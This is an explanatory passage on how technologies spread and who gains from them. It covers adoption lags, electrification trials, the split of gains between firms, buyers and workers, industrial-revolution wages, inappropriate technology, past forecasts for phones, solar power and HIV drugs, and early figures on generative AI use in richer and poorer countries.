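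### Shorter lags but a wider gap in use

A country can adopt a technology early and still use little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separated when a country adopts a technology from how much it uses it, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of a technology's use over time, late adoption shifts a country's curve to the right and low use shifts the whole curve down. They define intensity of use as the height of this curve after adjusting for the country's income. It combines how many people or firms use the technology with how much each uses it.

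Comin and Mestieri compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although they include Japan, with the rest. The figures below come from the trend lines they fitted:

| Year of invention | Typical lag, Western countries | Typical lag, other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 26% |

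The difference between Western and other countries in how long they took to adopt new technologies shrank from 42 years to about four, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. Western incomes were 1.9 times those elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculated that the changes in adoption lag and intensity of use could together explain about three-quarters of this growth in the income gap. They did not try to explain why intensity of use diverged.

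The trend in intensity is much less regular than the trend in lags. A technology's invention date explains only 11 per cent of the variation in intensity outside the West, compared with 41 per cent for lags. A steady widening of the intensity gap fits the data better, but the gap may have widened in one step around 1860. Comin and Mestieri put the average intensity in non-Western countries at 47 per cent of the Western level, but that average seems to include the Western countries. Leaving them out lowers it to about 36 per cent.

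In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and found a more hopeful pattern. The gap in intensity widened for technologies invented before 1990, as before, but narrowed for later ones. But the only later technologies in their data are the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and for these they counted the people living within reach of a signal, not the people using one. They therefore found that network coverage had converged, but most people in low-income countries are still offline, according to the ITU.

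Fink and his co-authors found that the average intensity for the internet, across all the countries in their data, was 44 per cent of the level in advanced economies. Wind and solar power are better evidence that the gap can close, because the researchers measured the electricity generated. The average intensity was 99 per cent of the advanced-economy level for wind and 81 per cent for solar, though these estimates cover only 32 and 35 countries respectively.

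### Telling delay from exclusion

When one group falls behind another, it may be about to catch up or it may never do so. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

share using it in year t = c / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here c is the highest share of the group that will ever adopt the technology, r is the speed of adoption, and m is the midpoint, the year the group reaches half of c. Suppose two groups both adopt at a rate of 0.5 a year, but the first reaches its midpoint in year 5 and the second in year 10. The table compares two cases for the second group. In one, all its members eventually adopt the technology. In the other, only half do, perhaps because the rest cannot afford it.

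| Year | First group | Second group, if it can reach 100% | Gap in points | Second group, if it can reach only 50% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 2% | 16 | 1% | 17 |
| 7.5 | 78% | 22% | 55 | 11% | 67 |
| 15 | 99% | 92% | 7 | 46% | 53 |

In year 2, a five-year delay and permanent exclusion look almost identical. By year 7.5 the gap has grown sharply in both cases, so someone who sees only that it is widening cannot tell which case it is. Nor can they tell from the present gap in AI use between countries. Finding out why people in the second group have not adopted the technology would help more, since a high price may fall but a lack of any use for the technology may not change.

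Even when a gap closes, the people who waited don't recover what they missed. In the first case, members of the second group miss about five years of use on average. If the technology is worth 100 dollars a year to each person, each loses about 500 dollars. A child who leaves school before a useful technology arrives may miss its benefits entirely.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that the logistic pattern breaks down once researchers measure how much people use a technology as well as whether they use it. Countries converged in their use of a typical technology at about 4 per cent a year. But much the same countries led and lagged from one technology to the next, so countries that adopt one technology late tend to have to catch up on others too.

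### Rural electrification

Electricity has been spreading for well over a century, but some villages still lack it, and governments have spent heavily to connect them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020), Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram tested what a connection does for rural households by randomly varying the price of joining the grid in 150 communities in western Kenya. Nearly every household accepted a free connection, but only about a quarter bought one for 171 dollars, and hardly any paid the usual price of 398 dollars.

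The newly connected households used very little electricity. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in their incomes, health or children's test scores over the next few years. Connecting a community also cost more than its households were willing to pay, though many may have valued a connection at more than they could pay because they had no way to borrow. Power cuts and long waits for a connection could also have put people off.

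In *Out of the Darkness and Into the Light?* (2024), Fiona Burlig and Louis Preonas studied India's national electrification programme, which reached more than 400,000 villages. At first only places with at least 300 people qualified, so they compared villages just above and just below that size. Electricity use rose, but they found little economic benefit in villages that small over the first few years. They found more benefit in larger villages, which have more customers and businesses to use the power.

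In both countries, people got electricity without much of the equipment that makes it productive, much as Peru got laptops without suitable lessons. A household with a few lights and a phone charger has not reorganised its work as American factories did. These studies also covered only a few years, too short a period to have detected the gains in those factories.

Evidence over longer periods is more favourable. In *Development Effects of Electrification* (2013), Molly Lipscomb, Mushfiq Mobarak and Tania Barham estimated that expanding Brazil's grid between 1960 and 2000 substantially raised incomes, education and property values in the counties it reached. They relied on differences in where the land suited hydroelectric dams, which is weaker evidence than a lottery. Their estimate covers whole counties, including factories and towns that could use the new power, so it does not show that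 the poorest rural households would eventually gain as much.

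## How gains are divided among sellers, users and workers

Electricity eventually raised output in American factories, but higher output alone does not show who gained. Firms may keep the gain as profit, buyers may get lower prices or better products, and workers may get higher pay. Some firms, buyers or workers can also lose while total output grows.

Economists measure buyers' gain as consumer surplus, the most buyers would have paid minus what they actually pay. Someone willing to pay $5 to send money home by bus, who instead pays 35 cents through M-Pesa, has a surplus of $4.65. Producer surplus is what sellers receive minus the cost of making the units they sell. If there are no fixed costs, it equals profit.

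### A cheaper lamp

Suppose that at a price of P dollars, buyers want 100 − P lamps a week. Each lamp costs 60 dollars to make, including 50 dollars in wages. A new machine reduces the labour needed, so wages fall to 30 dollars a lamp and the total cost to 40. The weekly result depends on who can use the machine:

| Market | Price | Lamps sold | Change in profit | Change in consumer surplus | Change in wages paid |
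|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms, all with the machine | $60 → $40 | 40 → 60 | 0 | +$1,000 | −$200 |
| Competing firms, only the inventor with the machine | Stays at about $60 | Stays at 40 | +$800 | About 0 | −$800 |
| One firm with no competitors | $80 → $70 | 20 → 30 | +$500 | +$250 | −$100 |

When every firm has the machine, competition pushes the price down to the new cost and buyers get the whole gain. An inventor with a patent on it can charge just under 60 dollars, because rivals using the old method would lose money at that price. Buyers then gain almost nothing until the patent expires. A monopolist cuts its price, because it earns more from the extra sales than it would from a higher margin, but it keeps two-thirds of the gain.

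Lamp workers receive less in all three markets, even when sellers keep nothing. Whether they end up worse off depends on what else they can earn. An economist who counts only profits and consumer surplus would report the same gain whether the displaced workers found equally good jobs or none.

### Nordhaus's 2 per cent

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming captured about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations from 1948 to 2001. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are those that a firm earns from innovation on top of a normal return on its capital.

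Nordhaus used productivity growth to measure what innovation was worth. From the relation between productivity and profits, he estimated that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the gain. He judged that this share then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as rivals copied or overtook them. A simplified version of the calculation is:

share kept = α × r / (r + λ)

Here α is the share of the gain that innovators keep at first, λ is the rate at which that share shrinks, and r is the discount rate (the rate at which later years count for less) minus the growth rate of the economy. If α is 0.07, λ is 0.2 and r is 0.09, innovators keep 2.2 per cent of the gain overall. Even if their share never shrank, they would keep only 7 per cent, so the result depends mostly on the low initial share. If they kept half of the gain at first and their share shrank at the same rate, they would keep about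 16 per cent overall.

In a follow-up, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gains. That fraction is an average over all productivity growth, including improvements from public research or better management that no firm could have charged for, so it does not mean that a typical technology company keeps 2 per cent of the value of its own product.

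Nordhaus also did not examine who the consumers were. In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (2019), Xavier Jaravel found that between 2004 and 2015, prices in American shops rose about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for high-income households than for low-income ones, or about 7 per cent over the eleven years. As richer households' spending grew, firms launched more products for them, and the extra competition held down the prices of similar products.

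Nordhaus's estimate also leaves out what workers lose when machines replace them, as in the lamp example.

### Estimates for digital firms

Innovators may keep a larger share of the gains today than they did in Nordhaus's period. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) that the average American listed company charged 21 per cent more than its marginal cost in 1980 and 61 per cent more by 2016. Other economists find a much smaller rise when they count more of a company's overheads as costs of production.

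In estimates for individual digital services, users still get most of the gain. Peter Cohen and colleagues, in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016), used sudden jumps in Uber's prices to see how many people stopped booking rides as fares rose. They found that each dollar spent on UberX, its standard service, gave passengers about $1.60 of consumer surplus. If Uber took a quarter of each fare, it received 25 cents for every $1.60 passengers gained, and it had to pay its costs out of that. The calculation leaves out Uber drivers' gains and taxi drivers' losses.

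Free services are harder to value because they have no price. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered people money to give up Facebook for a month and held some of them to their choices. The median user wanted about 48 dollars in 2016 and 38 dollars in 2017. Facebook's revenue in 2017 was roughly 7 dollars a month for each user in the United States and Canada. Facebook's share would be about 16 per cent of that revenue and the median user's 2017 valuation combined, well above Nordhaus's figure, although revenue overstates profit.

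Estimates of consumer surplus can overstate what users gain from a service, because people may stay on it only to avoid being left out. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, students wanted 59 dollars to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid 28 dollars for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Asking users one at a time would therefore show a large consumer surplus from TikTok, even though these students, on average, thought they would be better off if none of them used it.

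### Wages in the industrial revolution

The best-known evidence that workers can wait decades for a share of the gains comes from Britain. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

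In Allen's explanation, new machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce because most saving came from property owners. The profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and once they had built up enough capital, wages began to rise with productivity.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) focuses on cotton. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home, and former spinners found work as weavers. But between 1806 and 1820, handloom weavers' average weekly wages fell from 20 shillings to just over 8, and their real wages more than halved. A week's earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800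 and 103 pounds by about 1820, on a rough average of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in handloom weavers' pay largely to the power loom, but few factories had power looms when it happened. In 1820 there were about 14,000 power looms, and 11,000 factory weavers compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. The number of handloom weavers had more than doubled since 1788, and the trade was easy to enter, so competition among them probably pushed down their pay as well. The power loom explains more of the later decline in their number, which had fallen to 43,000 by 1850.

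They argue more broadly that higher average productivity does not guarantee higher wages. Employers hire according to what one more worker would add. If a machine lets two people do the work of ten, output per worker rises fivefold, but the employer may have no use for a third worker. Wages are more likely to rise if lower prices greatly increase sales, or if the technology creates new tasks for people. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains, and British workers at the time had no legal right to bargain collectively.

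### The dispute over the wage figures

Economic historians agree that the weavers suffered but not on what happened to workers as a whole. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates in which output per worker rose by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, instead of 46. Estimates of the rise in real earnings over the same years vary much more:

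| Source of the earnings estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

In Clark's figures, wages grew faster than output. Allen found neither Clark's wage series nor his output series convincing, and Crafts saw no good reason to prefer Clark's wage series or that of Humphries and Weisdorf. Even in Clark's figures, wages grew by only about 0.6 per cent a year.

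Part of the disagreement is about how much people worked. Most earlier estimates of annual income multiplied a day's wage by a guessed number of working days, so in *Unreal Wages?* Humphries and Weisdorf instead used the pay of men on annual contracts. They argue that the earlier estimates understate the working year during the industrial revolution. If so, annual incomes rose more than historians had thought, but partly because people worked more days, which is a smaller gain than earning the same income through higher daily pay.

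Crafts also disputed Allen's claim that labour's share of national income fell. Allen's figures show it dropping from 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860, while Crafts's show it rising to 60 per cent. Crafts adjusted wages for the prices of what Britain produced rather than what workers bought, which is the right comparison for dividing national income. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, but workers spent much of their pay on food, so an hour's pay was worth more cloth than before but not much more bread. Britain exported much of the cloth, so some of the gain went to buyers abroad. Profits did take a larger share of national income, but Crafts found that this came at the expense of landowners' rents.

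Workers may also have gained from technology even though their wages grew slowly. Britain's population grew about three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had before. Crafts calculated that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent, but real wages rose by about 12 per cent. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) likewise attributes stagnant wages to population growth. If this explanation is right, workers would have been poorer without the new technology, and slow wage growth is weaker evidence that owners took the gains.

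Crafts concluded that the period is a poor precedent for rapid automation, because productivity itself grew slowly and steam power contributed almost nothing to that growth before 1830. Whether or not Crafts is right, the weavers' experience shows that a trade can lose most of its income while buyers get cheaper goods, whatever happens to the average wage.

### Technology designed for other places

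People can also miss out because inventors did not design for their conditions. Economists call a technology inappropriate when it suits the countries that pay for research but works less well elsewhere. Michael Kremer reported in *Pharmaceuticals and the Developing World* (2002) that of 1,233 drugs licensed worldwide between 1975 and 1997, only 13 were for tropical diseases.

According to Harvard's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress*, about half of private investment in agricultural research takes place in the United States, and much modern research aims to make crops resist particular pests and diseases. A maize seed that resists the western corn rootworm, which worries American growers, may do nothing against the maize stalk borer that many African growers face.

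Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, combined records of where crop pests and diseases occur with data on patents, new plant varieties and farm output. For each crop, they measured the mismatch between two countries as:

mismatch = 1 − (pests found in both countries) / √(pests in first country × pests in second country)

If a crop has 40 pests in one country and 90 in another, and 30 of them occur in both, the mismatch is 1 − 30/60, or 0.5. It is 0 if the two countries have exactly the same pests and 1 if they share none.

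Moscona and Sastry then compared different crops within the same pair of countries. Two countries may share most of their wheat pests but few of their maize pests, so general differences in wealth, trade or farming skill cannot explain why wheat varieties move between them more readily than maize varieties. They found that innovation concentrated on the pests of the leading research countries. Where a crop's pests differed more from those in the leading countries, fewer new varieties arrived and farmers produced less of the crop.

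One estimate, based on an economic model, attributes 15 to 20 per cent of the differences between countries in agricultural productivity to technology unsuited to local conditions. That figure depends on the model and on comparisons between crops, and it may not apply to industries where local conditions matter less. It also leaves at least 80 per cent to other causes. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) lists several, including weak education, poor management and lack of credit.

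The mismatch can shrink when more countries begin to do research. In *Appropriate Entrepreneurship?*, a paper listed in Moscona (2026), Josh Lerner and colleagues found that as China's start-ups grew, more new companies appeared in the same industries in other emerging economies, especially those with conditions similar to China's.

### When a small seller's share means broad benefit

If sellers keep 2 per cent of a gain worth 100 billion dollars, the other 98 billion averages about 290 dollars for each of 340 million people. But some people may gain much more than others. Most people will benefit only if they buy the product or something it makes cheaper, and only if the product works in their conditions. A better seed can help families who own no land by making the grain they buy cheaper, but not if the crop can't withstand the pests where that grain is grown.

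Competition also has to continue for buyers to gain. A patent holder in the lamp market passes on almost nothing at first, and buyers benefit later only if rivals are then free to copy the machine. A company that can buy its rivals or lock in its customers may keep its initial share of the gains for much longer than Nordhaus assumed.

People who lose work to a new technology benefit from lower prices overall only if they find comparable work before their lost earnings exceed what they save as shoppers. Suppose a weaver in 1806 earned 20 shillings a week and spent 2 of them on cotton goods. If the price of those goods then halved, he would save 1 shilling a week, but by 1820 the average weaver was earning almost 12 shillings a week less.

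The total gain may still be large enough to compensate workers who lose out, but someone has to arrange the payment. Handloom weavers repeatedly petitioned Parliament for help, at a time when fewer than one man in ten could vote, and their wages kept falling.

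## Technologies that spread as far as forecast, or further

Online courses, One Laptop per Child and telemedicine are familiar examples partly because they disappointed people, so they cannot show how often forecasts overshoot. Mobile phones, solar power and HIV drugs all spread further than influential people expected, although forecasts for each were mixed overall.

### Mobile phones

According to a popular story, AT&T asked McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones there would be in 2000, and McKinsey answered 900,000. Accounts of the forecast disagree about its date, scope and source. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates it to 1980 and says it covered the United States, while So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* makes it a worldwide figure. *The Development of Cellular Phones* attributes it to AT&T itself, in 1983. In the oldest of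 these accounts, from the mid-1990s, the business professors Sheth and Sisodia attribute it to AT&T's Bell Labs. None of the accounts identifies the original document.

The most reliable source is Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). Hausman, an MIT economist, wrote that around the time of AT&T's break-up in the early 1980s, AT&T predicted about 1 million American cellular subscribers in 1999. He cited no document either, but he had studied the industry closely, so AT&T probably did make such a forecast. McKinsey's part in it is unconfirmed. There were already 42 million subscribers by the end of 1996, and InternetNews' *Wireless broadband changing face of telecom* cites a Census Bureau figure of nearly 110 million users in 2000, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 100.

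A less famous estimate has a clearer origin. AT&T ran a trial in Chicago from 1979 with about 2,000 paying customers, according to Davis in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*. From the results, the industry estimated that 2 per cent of the population, or about 4.6 million people, might eventually subscribe. That was five times the famous figure, but about 39 per cent of the population had a mobile phone in 2000.

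Forecasts over shorter periods were much closer. In a 1986 survey of 27 local networks, subscriber numbers six months after launch were 14 per cent above forecast. Around 1987, forecasts for five years ahead ranged up to 4 per cent of the population or more, and the actual share in 1992 was about 4 per cent. Longer-range and worldwide forecasts continued to undershoot:

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
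|---|---|---|
| Industry view in the mid-1990s, reported by Sheth and Sisodia | Well over 100 million subscribers worldwide in 1998 | About 320 million |
| ITU, 1999 | Mobile subscribers outnumber fixed lines around 2005 | 2002 |
| Strategy Analytics, reported by InternetNews | 1.9 billion subscribers worldwide in 2006 | About 2.7 billion |

Early forecasters were estimating demand for an expensive car phone. Sheth and Sisodia report that a handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and less than $100 ten years later. Average revenue per American subscriber fell from $197 a month in 1985 to about $70. A forecast based on the original price could have been reasonable for the car phone but too low for the cheaper handheld phones that soon replaced it.

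Americans also gained a lot from the phones. Hausman estimated the consumer surplus at about 50 billion dollars a year, roughly twice what subscribers spent on the service, though with a standard error of about 22 billion. In poorer countries, the best-known evidence comes from *The Digital Provide* (2007), in which Robert Jensen studied fishermen in Kerala, India, as phone coverage spread along the coast. The fishermen began calling ahead to find out which market needed fish. Their profits rose by 8 per cent, and the price of sardines fell by 4 per cent, so buyers who had no phone gained too.

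Mobile phones have spread widely, but not to everyone. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) reports that 82 per cent of people aged ten and over own one. Among those who do not, women outnumber men by 67 per cent. In Africa, 66 per cent own a phone but only 36 per cent use the internet, so many phone owners there cannot use services that need a connection.

### Solar power

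The central scenario in the International Energy Agency's 2010 *World Energy Outlook* had the world's solar capacity reaching about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world passed that level in January 2015, according to a review by Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell, *The Projections for the Future and Quality in the Past of the World Energy Outlook for Solar PV and Other Renewable Energy Technologies* (2015). By the end of 2024, capacity was more than 1,800 gigawatts, ten times the agency's figure.

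The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts. The 2010 figure assumed only policies that governments had already adopted or announced, and several governments later did more. If McKinsey deserves credit for stating its conditions, so does the IEA. But new policies are unlikely to explain the whole error, because the agency's scenarios repeatedly showed annual installations levelling off while they kept rising.

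Forecasters also underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. For *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a fall of 23 per cent, and the actual rate to a fall of 80 per cent.

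Way and his co-authors based their own forecasts partly on Wright's law, which relates a product's cost to the total amount ever made:

cost = c₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, c₀ is the cost at Q₀, and b measures how quickly costs fall as Q grows. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by about 20 per cent, and ten doublings cut it by 89 per cent. A forecaster who applies this law and expects few sales will also expect high costs, which will then seem to justify the low sales forecast.

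Way and his co-authors tested their methods on past data for more than 50 technologies. But long cost records tend to exist only for products that people kept buying, so the test is less useful for learning to recognise a future success. Expectations for solar power have also overshot in the past. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter set a goal for the United States to get 20 per cent of its energy from the sun by 2000, counting hydropower and wood. All renewable sources supplied about 6 per cent in 2000.

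Solar power has spread less widely across countries than the world total suggests. The IEA's *Africa Energy Outlook 2022* reported that Africa had 60 per cent of the world's best solar sites but only 1 per cent of solar capacity worldwide. Cheaper panels can change this quickly. According to the energy research group Ember, Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mostly for homes and businesses trying to avoid expensive grid power. People who cannot afford panels may be worse off as a result, because fewer customers are left to pay for the grid.

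### HIV drugs

In 2000, a year's supply of the drug combinations that control HIV cost more than 10,000 dollars per patient. The Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a year's supply for 350 dollars in 2001, and by the mid-2020s the price in poorer countries had fallen below 50 dollars.

Some officials doubted that cheap drugs would help much. Andrew Natsios, who ran the American government's aid agency, told the *Boston Globe* in 2001 that many Africans did not use clocks and so could not take pills at set times. In *Adherence to Antiretroviral Therapy in Sub-Saharan Africa and North America* (2006), Edward Mills and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that 77 per cent of African patients took their drugs reliably enough, compared with 55 per cent of North American patients. But many of the African patients were in small, well-run programmes. In *Patient Retention in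 Antiretroviral Therapy Programs in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2007), Sydney Rosen and colleagues found that programmes kept only about 60 per cent of patients for two years.

Official targets for HIV treatment were at first too high and later too low. In 2003 the World Health Organization aimed to have 3 million people in poorer countries on treatment by the end of 2005. The number was 1.3 million by then and reached 3 million two years later. In 2011 United Nations members set a target of 15 million by the end of 2015, and countries reached it about nine months early. By 2024, according to UNAIDS, 31.6 million people were on treatment.

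According to UNAIDS, 87 per cent of people with HIV in 2024 knew they had it, 89 per cent of those were on treatment, and treatment suppressed the virus in 94 per cent of those taking it. Multiplying these shares shows that the virus was suppressed in 73 per cent of everyone with HIV, which is higher than the best national malaria cure rate that Galactionova and her colleagues estimated for children in Africa.

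Poor people received much of the benefit. *Increases in Adult Life Expectancy in Rural South Africa* (2013), by Jacob Bor and colleagues, studied a poor district where public clinics began offering the drugs in 2004. Adult life expectancy there rose from 49 years in 2003 to more than 60 in 2011, mainly because fewer people died of HIV. Foreign governments paid for much of the treatment in the poorest countries, and clinics closed or cut services when the United States froze foreign aid in early 2025.

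### Studies of forecast accuracy

Researchers have also scored larger collections of forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested which features of a forecast make it more accurate. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended the work to predictions at least ten years ahead, including ones about the economy, population and the environment. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967.

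| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% correct up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 423, in six fields | Event happened close to the predicted date | Better than uninformed guesses |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | A fully tested system existed, was on sale or was in trial use | Average score of 0.76 out of 1 |
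| Albright | 100, on technology | Innovation occurred by 2000 | Fewer than half correct overall, about 80% in computers and communication |

"Close to the predicted date" meant within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 counted as correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. An event in 1995 counted as a miss, just like one in 2010, so the 14 per cent hit rate does not mean the other 86 per cent overshot. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict a date too late as too early, and so did Mullins. That is evidence against a general tendency to expect new technologies too soon. But an event that never happened has no date to compare, so this finding probably leaves out some of the worst overshoots.

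Kott and Perconti's score is higher partly because their marking was easier. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged the forecasts and could give partial credit. A forecast got a full mark if even one such system had been tested anywhere in the world. Forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87 and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, a gap similar to the one Albright found. Kott and Perconti did not count important technologies that nobody had forecast, so their score doesn't measure how often forecasters missed a success.

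These studies mostly measure whether a technology arrived. Mullins's rules count a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as correct, but not a forecast that they would be common. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored adoption because it depends on markets and wars as well as on technology. They do describe TechCast, a forecasting project that predicts when 30 per cent of potential users in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. Its forecasts for ten years ahead were typically accurate to within about three years. An accurate adoption date still does not show whether users benefited or who they were.

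Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned Mullins's study, found it hard to learn much from the results. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" meant thousands, millions or billions of people. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and some predictions were much easier than others, so a high hit rate does not necessarily show skill. Mullins's team could verify only 57 per cent of the forecasts they considered clear enough to assess.

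### Features that may explain wide spread

Four features might explain why some technologies spread so far: they ask little of users, benefit them quickly, need few complements or have a public body paying for delivery. The entries below are rough judgements:

| Technology | Effort for users | When users benefit | Main complements | Public money for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Low | At once | Network, electricity | Little |
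| Solar power | Low after installation | From the first bill, but costs take years to recover | Finance, grid or batteries | Large early subsidies |
| HIV drugs | Daily pills for life | Within months, if ill | Tests, clinics, reliable supplies | Most of the cost in poorer countries |
| Mobile money | Low | At once | Phones, agents | Little |
| Online courses | Many hours of study | Months or years later | Earlier education, tutors | Little |
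| One Laptop per Child | Years of learning | Years later | Teachers, lessons, repairs | Most of the cost |
| Telemedicine | Low | At once | Willing doctors, insurers | Often substantial |

The explanation that best fits these results is that technologies spread when they benefit people quickly. Phones and mobile money were useful from the first day, whereas students had to study for months before a course could help them get a job. An Economist special report on mobile phones observed that even very poor people pay to make calls, because a call can replace a journey or let a trader find out the price in another market. But a video appointment also saves a journey, and most American patients still see their doctors in person.

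HIV drugs spread widely even though they require daily effort from patients and depend on clinics and laboratories, so a technology can succeed even if it is hard to use and needs many supporting services. Governments and donors supplied those services along with the drugs. Governments also bought most of One Laptop per Child's machines, but many did not provide enough repairs or training. Public money seems to help most when it covers everything a technology needs, although one success and one failure are too few to establish this.

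Falling prices may explain the low forecasts better than any feature in the table. High prices had kept many people from using phones, solar panels and HIV drugs, and all three became at least several times cheaper. Online courses were free from the start, so price cuts could not bring in more students.

Explanations like these are easy to produce once the results are known. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, so seven technologies could each have a different combination, and some rule would then fit any pattern of success and failure. Hindsight may also have biased the ratings. If mobile phones had failed in rural Africa, the table might list "walking to another village to charge the battery" under effort. A better test would be to rate new technologies on the same features and publish the ratings before anyone knows which ones will spread.

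Whether forecasts appear to overshoot depends as much on which forecasts are chosen as on which technologies. AT&T launched the Picturephone, a video telephone, in 1970 and expected about a million to be in use by 1980, but it attracted only a few hundred subscribers. Within about 15 years, AT&T had predicted roughly a million users both for this product and for another that reached more than 100 million. Muehlhauser observes that whether people cite prescient long-range forecasts or failed ones depends on whether they trust such forecasts.

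### What a fair test would need

Forecasts of broad benefit have overshot many times, but nobody has shown that most of them do. Even if overshooting and undershooting were equally common, four forecasts drawn at random would all overshoot one time in 16, and well-known disappointments are not a random sample. Forecasts that underestimated mobile phones, solar power and HIV drugs do not settle the question either, because they mostly concerned subscribers, gigawatts, costs or patients. A forecaster can underestimate how far a technology will spread while overestimating how much each user will gain.

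A fair test would start with a sample of benefit forecasts chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. Researchers could collect every forecast of benefits from new technology that governments, development banks, consultancies and companies published in a given year, then draw 100 at random. For each one, they would record:

- whether it is a prediction or a potential estimate, and how confident its author is;
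- the expected gain, the date and the people who are supposed to receive it;
- the baseline and the data that will later show whether they did.

They would also record a simple forecast to compare with each one, such as a continuation of the existing trend. On the due date, people with no stake in the technology would score the size, speed and breadth of the gain separately. The results would cover every forecast in the sample, including those too vague to score, since leaving them out could make forecasters look more or less accurate than they are. If half of all such forecasts overshoot, a sample of 100 would usually show between 40 and 60 per cent overshooting.

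Researchers could get a faster answer by sampling forecasts from old archives under a rule fixed in advance, but they would still know which technologies had succeeded, and they might struggle to find data on who gained. Testing forecasts published today would avoid the first problem and let researchers plan how to collect that data, but a ten-year forecast would take ten years to score.

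## Who uses AI and what field trials have found

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, has been widely used only since late 2022. Researchers can already estimate who uses it, but they know much less about its net effect, because field trials take a year or more to run and report, and most published trials tested models that companies have since replaced.

### Use in richer and poorer countries

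Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 27.5 per cent in the Global North, which is mostly rich industrial countries, and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reported that the gap had already widened during 2025. The latest figures in the table come from the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), which described the next edition. The table's last column divides the North's share by the South's.

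| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
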